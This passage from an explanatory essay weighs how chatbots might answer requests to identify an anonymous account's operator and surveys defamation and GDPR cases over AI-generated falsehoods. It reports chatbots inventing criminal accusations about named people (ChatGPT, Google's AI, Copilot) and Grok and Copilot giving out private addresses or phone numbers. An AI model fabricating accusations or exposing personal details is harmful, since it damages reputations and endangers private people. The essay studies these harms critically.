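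Grok's record also shows that a general rule may achieve little. Grok supplied the addresses in Futurism's test even though xAI's terms already prohibited using it to violate someone's privacy. Grok's model card, a document that describes a model and its safeguards, mentioned filters to reject harmful requests but didn't specifically list requests for personal information among them.

Anthropic guides Claude with a document called a constitution, which thezvi describes as emphasising character and virtue, whereas OpenAI emphasises principles and rules of action. Claude's reply in Sherman's test was that giving an address would mean sharing private information without the person's consent. That reason doesn't obviously apply to a false name. The reply from Google's Gemini mentioned both privacy and safety, and safety is the more useful reason because it applies to the bookkeeper whether or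 not she runs the account. These are single replies to a question about addresses, so they are limited evidence of how either company would want its model to handle a question about who runs an account.

### Six possible answers

An assistant could respond to the restaurant owner's question in several ways. The table shows whom each response would name in the invented town and the main harm that would remain.

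| Response | Who gets named | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name the best match | The bookkeeper | Everything described above |
| Give a hedged guess | The bookkeeper | The user drops the hedge |
| List several candidates | The bookkeeper and other people with web pages | More uninvolved people come under suspicion |
| Report only published attributions, with denials | Nobody at first | The rumour later counts as published |
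| Suggest the platform, the police or a court | Nobody | The process is slow or fails |
| Decline to name anyone | Nobody | The user tries another tool |

A hedged guess would be a fair compromise if the hedge were accurate and people repeated it along with the name. An accurate hedge here would give the bookkeeper a 1 in 3 chance of being the right person. The chatbot can't calculate that because it has no information about the other two residents.

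A Techdirt reader reported getting a hedged answer after asking Claude about a comment the reader had written on the site. Claude first described a type of writer interested in technology and civil liberties, then said the style was closest to that of the site's founder or someone who reads him heavily. The description was good, since the reader had followed the site for more than 15 years. But the only person Claude named was the founder, who hadn't written the comment, and a name is easier to repeat than a description.

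A list of candidates would put three uninvolved people under suspicion instead of one, even though it seems fairer because it doesn't single anyone out. The chatbot can find only one of the three residents who fit, so it would have to fill the rest of the list with people who fit less well and happen to have web pages, perhaps a retired chef and a food blogger. The operator still wouldn't be on it. A list of all three residents who fit would show the user how weak the evidence was, but it would also expose two uninvolved people along with the operator.

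Reporting published attributions works well for famous cases. A chatbot asked who invented Bitcoin should say that The New York Times named Adam Back, that he denies it and that the evidence is disputed. Refusing to discuss him would protect nobody, because the article is easy to find. Nobody has published an attribution for the account in the town, so at first a chatbot following this policy would have no name to report.

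The policy gets harder to apply once the rumour is online, because a post in a local group is published in the sense that anyone can read it. The assistant would need a stricter test, such as whether a named journalist or organisation has investigated the claim and is prepared to answer for it. Newsweek's story about Dorian Nakamoto would have passed that test, so the assistant should also give the denial and the main reasons for doubt. It should leave out a private person's name if the only source is a thread of people agreeing with one another.

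Referring a user to the platform, the police or a court makes most sense when the user has a problem beyond curiosity. A platform can remove a false review without revealing who wrote it. It may also hold sign-up records, which are much better evidence than a resemblance because they don't depend on which residents have web pages, though they can still mislead if several people share an account or an internet connection. The police can investigate threats, and a court can sometimes order a company to disclose what it knows. But if the restaurant owner just dislikes an honest review, none of these should help him, and an assistant could more usefully help him write a reply.

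Declining to name anyone is the best default for a private person, but a refusal such as "I can't reveal who runs this account" suggests that the chatbot has identified the person. A more accurate reply would explain that the posts don't show who runs the account, that several people in a town of this size would fit, and that a web search would find only the ones with a public page.

The assistant also has to be consistent when the user suggests names. If it says there is no reason to suspect the baker but declines to comment on the bookkeeper, the restaurant owner will think it's the bookkeeper. It should give the same explanation for both unless it has evidence that rules one out.

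Such a default needs exceptions, because refusing to say who George Eliot was, or which company openly runs a corporate account, protects nobody. The case for declining is strong when the person named would be alive and private, when nobody has reliably established the attribution, and when being named could bring them trouble.

### Good reasons for wanting a name

Some people who want to identify an account are trying to protect the public. Business Standard reports that the techniques Lermen and colleagues tested could help fact-checkers and investigators find coordinated propaganda accounts, bot networks run by one operator, and people who run several pseudonymous accounts. Investigators already do much of this work by hand, connecting small clues across many accounts. An assistant that refuses every request to identify an account could slow them down while doing little to hinder propagandists.

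However, much of this work doesn't require anyone's legal name. A fact-checker who shows that one operator controls thirty accounts has exposed the deception, whoever the operator is. An assistant could help compare the accounts' posting times, repeated phrases and links without suggesting who runs them. It might still include an innocent user's account in the network by mistake, which would harm that user, but strangers can't turn up at someone's home with only a username.

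Sometimes the operator's identity is itself newsworthy, for example if the operator is a government official. Journalists then need to be able to investigate, and an assistant could help them test a name they already have by listing what would count against it and estimating how many other people might fit. But a chatbot can't tell a reporter from a stalker who claims to be one. Developers could offer more capable tools to organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked, and keep records of how those organisations use them. That would make misuse easier to trace, but strict thresholds would still be necessary because professional reporters have also named the wrong person.

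Victims of harassment have a stronger personal claim than either the restaurant owner or a reporter. An anonymous account may be threatening them, and official channels often fail to help. A commenter on The Shamblog described deleting a social media page after a stalker flooded it with insults from 300 bots. The commenter thought the police weren't equipped to deal with such abuse and website operators didn't care. Telling someone in that position to contact the platform may not help.

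But a wrong name can hurt the victim as well. She might confront a man who has done nothing, lose credibility with the police, and stop taking precautions against the person actually threatening her. Without guessing who is responsible, an assistant can help her preserve the messages with their dates, write a clear report, plan for her safety and find a support organisation. If she already suspects a former partner, it can help her set out her reasons for the police, along with anything that points the other way, without telling her that she is right. None of this guarantees that the police will act, and some victims will reasonably feel let down by an assistant that could search for the culprit but won't.

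There is also the practical objection that a refusal may send people to a less careful tool. Grok behaved differently from the other chatbots when asked for addresses, which suggests that such tools are available. But not everyone who is refused will look for one.

Suppose 200 curious residents ask who runs the account, and each person who gets the bookkeeper's name has a 2% chance of posting it. If the chatbot always names her, the chance that at least one of them posts it is 98%. If it always declines, and 10% of the residents then ask another tool that names her, 20 people get the name and the chance of a post falls to 33%. The refusals keep the name from 90% of the people who asked but cut the chance of a rumour by only about two-thirds, because a single post is enough to start one.

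The hardest part of the objection to answer is that the less careful tool may also be less accurate. In Wen and Li's experiment, the least accurate set-ups were also the worst at obeying an instruction not to identify anyone. If only careless chatbots name people, a larger share of the names in circulation will be false, even if there are fewer of them.

A good explanation might help users even when they turn to another tool. Someone who gets a bare refusal may think the chatbot is hiding the answer, and then believe the first tool that supplies one. If the chatbot explains that several residents would fit, and that a search can find only those with a web page, the user has a reason to doubt a confident answer from another tool. Researchers could test this by giving some volunteers the bare refusal and others the explanation, then showing both groups a false name from a second chatbot and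 counting how many in each group believed it.

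## What the law offers a person wrongly named

In the United States, a person wrongly named can sue for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the European Union, they can also demand that a company correct or erase false data about them. Both routes are usually too slow to stop a rumour in its first days.

### What a claimant must show

The details vary by state, but an American claimant generally has to show four things:

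- The defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant, of a kind that damages a reputation.
- The defendant published it, which only requires that one other person received it.
- The defendant was at fault.
- The claimant suffered harm. Some states presume this if the accusation is serious enough, but Tennessee doesn't, as Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, explains.

The first point can be a problem even for someone who is plainly the wrong person. Defamation law protects reputation rather than safety. Calling a man Bitcoin's inventor may make him a target for robbers, but it may not hurt his reputation, because many people admire that inventor. Proving falsity can also be awkward. The bookkeeper in the invented town would have to show that she doesn't run the restaurant account, and the best evidence might be the platform's sign-up records, which could expose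 the real operator.

How much fault a claimant must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A private person usually has to show only negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant, whether spiteful or not, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

An accusation doesn't automatically make its target a public figure. After the Boston bombing, the broadcaster Glenn Beck repeatedly accused a Saudi student of financing the attack. Investigators had questioned the student and publicly cleared him. He sued, and Beck argued that the student was a public figure. A federal judge disagreed because the press attention "was involuntary and, indeed, unwanted", according to Courthouse News. WBUR's *Settlement Reached In Bombing Victim's Defamation Lawsuit Against Glenn Beck*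 (2016) reports that the two sides settled. The same reasoning would help the gun-shop owner called Steven Grove more than the newspaper publisher, who might already count as a public figure.

### The "Bag Men" suit

On April 18, 2013, the New York Post filled its front page with a photograph of two marathon spectators, aged 16 and 24, with the headline "BAG MEN" and, below it, "Feds seek these two pictured at Boston Marathon." Online sleuths had already circulated their pictures. Each had gone to the police voluntarily a few hours earlier and learned that he wasn't a suspect, according to ABA Journal's *NY Post settles defamation suit over 'Bag Men' headline*. The 16-year-old came home from a track meet to find a crowd of reporters interviewing his parents.

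In June 2013 the two sued the Post for defamation, infliction of emotional distress and invasion of privacy. The Post replied that it had not named them or called them suspects, and that it had accurately reported a genuine email in which law enforcement officers were trying to identify them. A small box on the cover said there was "no direct evidence linking them to the crime".

The claim was therefore partly about what the cover implied. A lawyer quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A closer look at the “Bag Men” defamation lawsuit* gave the example of a newspaper reporting that a married man walked into a hotel with another woman and that the hotel is in a district known for prostitution. Both statements could be true and still be defamatory in combination.

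In March 2014 Judge Judith Fabricant of the Massachusetts Superior Court refused to dismiss the defamation claims. The media had widely reported that the bombs arrived in backpacks or duffel bags, and she thought a reasonable reader could take the cover to mean that the pair were the bombers, or at least that investigators suspected them. She rejected the Post's argument that it had published a "fair report" of official action, and thought a jury could find its conduct "extreme and outrageous", according to Insurance Journal (2014).

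The disclaimer didn't protect the Post either. Fabricant wrote that even if a reader noticed it among the much larger headlines, it "would have accomplished little to dispel the overall impact". HuffPost's *Boston Bombing Libel Suit Settles* quotes her reasoning that prosecutors can prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt without direct evidence, so a lack of direct evidence hardly clears anyone.

Fabricant decided only that the case could continue, and the parties settled in September 2014 before a jury heard it. They didn't disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the pair received a large sum or nothing. WBUR's *Settlement Reached In Marathon Defamation Lawsuit* (2014) reports that lawyers for both sides called the outcome amicable, and *New York Post Reaches Settlement in Boston Marathon Libel Case* (2014) reports that each side paid its own legal fees.

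The plaintiffs might have done worse under New York law. Massachusetts required them to show negligence, but New York requires even private people to show "gross irresponsibility" when a story is of public concern. A former New York Times lawyer told the Reporters Committee that the police email would have given the Post a good chance of winning in New York.

### Hedges and question marks

In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law protects opinions unless they imply provably false facts, a rule summarised in Midpage's *Mullane v. Breaking Media, Inc*. Whether somebody runs an account is a provable fact, so writing "I think it's the bookkeeper" offers little protection if readers will assume that the writer has evidence. Writers have a better defence if they set out all their evidence and admit how weak it is, because readers can then judge the guess for themselves.

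A cautious article may not protect a publisher from liability for a reckless headline. The Reporters Committee describes a tabloid that announced on its cover that police thought a witness in the O.J. Simpson case "did it". The article, seventeen pages into the issue, explained that "it" meant perjury. A federal appeals court was not persuaded that this explanation cured the headline. Newsweek's cautious wording about Dorian Nakamoto may likewise not have been enough to protect the magazine.

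When an accusation is phrased as a question, the issue is presumably still what a reasonable reader would understand. The Reddit title about whether Sunil Tripathi was the second bomber was closer to a real question than the Post's cover was to a neutral report. But his family would have faced a more basic obstacle, because American law generally doesn't allow claims for defaming the dead.

### Why a forum is harder to sue than a newspaper

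The "Bag Men" pair could sue a newspaper, but they would have had little chance against the websites where their pictures first circulated. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone uses Facebook to defame a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta, as Reason explains. Without this rule, a site with millions of posts would have a strong incentive to delete anything that might be defamatory, including true accusations.

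The person who wrote the post may be anonymous, unable to pay damages, or both. Section 230 also protects users, so people who only repost someone else's accusation may be immune. In the Tripathi case, that immunity could have covered many of the people who spread the claim, but not those who made it in their own words.

It is much less clear that Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. In GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Jess Miers, a lawyer for a technology trade group, argues that it should, because the output depends entirely on what users ask for. Her argument is strongest when a user manipulates a chatbot into writing something false, and weak in the restaurant owner's case, because the owner asked who ran an account and supplied no name.

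Another possible defence is that a chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote. *Defamation by chatbot*, a Daily Journal article by a lawyer who is suing Google over its AI, cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also build their sentences from words and patterns they have encountered, and are still liable for what they say. The article says the defence should fail if the falsehood didn't exist in any form before the chatbot published it. That would help the bookkeeper with the chatbot's first answer, but her claim gets harder once the chatbot is repeating a rumour it found in the local group.

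Courts have so far mostly ruled on related questions, as in the two cases below, rather than on chatbots inventing facts about a person. In March 2026 a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in Bouck v. Meta because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. The court later dismissed the case on securities-law grounds, according to Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In 2024 the same court found that a site keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate posts, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* notes.

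Congress could settle whether AI companies have such immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have made clear that they do not (Fortune, 2025).

### Walters v. OpenAI

In the best-known defamation cases about chatbots, the chatbot makes a false claim about a person whose name is already known, and nobody is trying to find out who operates a persona. A court would probably still start from these cases if someone sued over being wrongly named as a persona's operator.

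In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was invented. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

The court gave three reasons, which Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes at length. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, and he knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and that its information ended before the lawsuit began.

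The second reason was that Walters couldn't prove fault. As a public figure he had to show actual malice, and he had no evidence of it. He couldn't show negligence either, because he offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make mistakes, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to avoid errors, and Walters didn't rebut this.

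The third was that Walters admitted he had suffered no harm. He also could not get punitive damages, because he hadn't asked for a correction or retraction, according to the ABA Journal.

The bookkeeper would have a much better case because she is a private person, her neighbours believed the accusation, and she lost clients. But she would still need to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and she would probably have to pay an expert to say so.

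Goldman, a law professor, thinks the suit was too weak for us to learn much from it, but he warns that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, this kind of litigation will end. Disclaimers should count for less when people share an answer without them.

Walters would probably have struggled in England too. Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement.

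### Starbuck v. Google

A pending case in Delaware is more promising for claimants. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its AI tools had invented accusations of sexual assault, criminal convictions and other misconduct. He says he first warned the company in 2023. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit.

Adams distinguished Walters, which the Georgia court had decided after the parties had gathered evidence. She would not assume that Google's disclaimers defeated the claim, since there was no evidence yet of which users had seen them. Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement. Starbuck had written to Google's legal department before the answers he was suing over appeared, which might help him prove that the company knew they were false. Google argued only about publication, actual malice and damages, so Adams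 did not have to decide whether Section 230 applied.

This victory is limited, because a Delaware claimant only has to show at this stage that success is possible. One of Starbuck's main allegations is that Google's AI produced a response stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted that this could be true. But the chatbot has generated false convictions, and its user count may also be false, so Starbuck will need better evidence later.

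### Two German cases

Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. It described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler of widows. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these descriptions came from defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave out his address and phone number, according to Futurism.

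Microsoft's attempts to remove the claims worked only temporarily, according to the AI Incident Database. Bernklau's legal action initially failed, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*.

Bernklau found the falsehood by searching for himself. Someone wrongly linked to a pseudonymous persona may not be able to find the error that way, because it might appear only when somebody asks about the persona, which she may never have heard of.

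Two Munich publishing companies had more success against Google. Its AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, had falsely linked them to subscription traps and other dubious practices. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court granted an interim injunction prohibiting Google from repeating the claims.

Under German law, a search engine is normally liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the court refused to extend that privilege to Google's AI summary. Courts created the privilege because the internet would be unusable without search engines, but people can manage without an AI summary. The summary also contained claims that appeared in none of the pages it cited, so the court treated those claims as Google's own.

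Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this, partly because nothing in the summary indicated that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might change the outcome in another case. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may also consider the wider question in an appeal from a separate ruling in Hamm.

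### Correction and erasure in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate. People can ask them to correct false data, and in some circumstances to erase it, without having to prove negligence or damage to their reputation. The GDPR might therefore help someone whom a chatbot falsely calls Bitcoin's inventor. It would be less useful against an accurate report of a disputed claim, such as a chatbot's statement that The New York Times named Adam Back as the inventor.

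The main test of these rights against a chatbot concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. According to The Decoder, it combined this claim with his real hometown and the correct number and gender of his children. As with Walters and Bernklau, the question to the chatbot started from his name.

On March 20, 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority (noyb's *Complaint*, 2025), asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. A noyb lawyer argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer saying it may not be true. Confirmed violations can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's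 defamatory AI hallucinations*.

The Irish regulator has taken over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. This is discouraging because Holmen's case is unusually simple. He can easily show that he didn't murder his children. The bookkeeper has the harder task of proving that she didn't write some anonymous reviews.

Even a favourable decision may be hard to carry out. There may be no single record to delete, and a fix for one question may not work for another.

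### Speed, cost and repair

| Case | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Bag Men" pair v. New York Post | Nearly 16 months | Settlement, terms undisclosed |
| Walters v. OpenAI | About two years | OpenAI won |
| Starbuck v. Google | Nine months to survive the first motion | Continuing |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Less than five months | Interim injunction, Google said it would appeal |
| Holmen's complaint about OpenAI | 20 months so far | No decision |

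The Munich figure is an upper limit, based on a case number from 2026. An interim injunction is the fastest of these remedies because the court acts before a full trial. But it may still come too late, since most of the false tweets about Sunil Tripathi appeared within a single night.

American litigants usually pay their own lawyers even if they win. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms against Walters, by Goldman's count. If a suit cost the bookkeeper $60,000 and gave her a 30% chance of winning $150,000, she would on average recover $45,000 and lose $15,000 overall, assuming the defendant could pay. The person who posted her name may have no money, Section 230 protects the forum, and the chatbot's developer has expensive lawyers. By contrast, the Munich court ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs, and filing a GDPR complaint is free.

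None of these remedies can make people forget an accusation. Money can replace lost income, and an injunction can stop one company from repeating particular claims, but neither reaches everyone who saw the claims. A confidential settlement does especially little to repair a reputation because the public learns nothing from it. Steven Hatfill at least obtained a published retraction, though it was limited.

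The cheapest first step is to write to the author, the forum and the chatbot's developer, quoting the false statement and asking for a correction. Sometimes this works within days. If it doesn't, the letter may strengthen a later claim. Walters lost any chance of punitive damages because he didn't ask for a correction, while Starbuck's letters helped his case proceed. The main risk is that a hostile forum publishes the letter and spreads the accusation to new readers.
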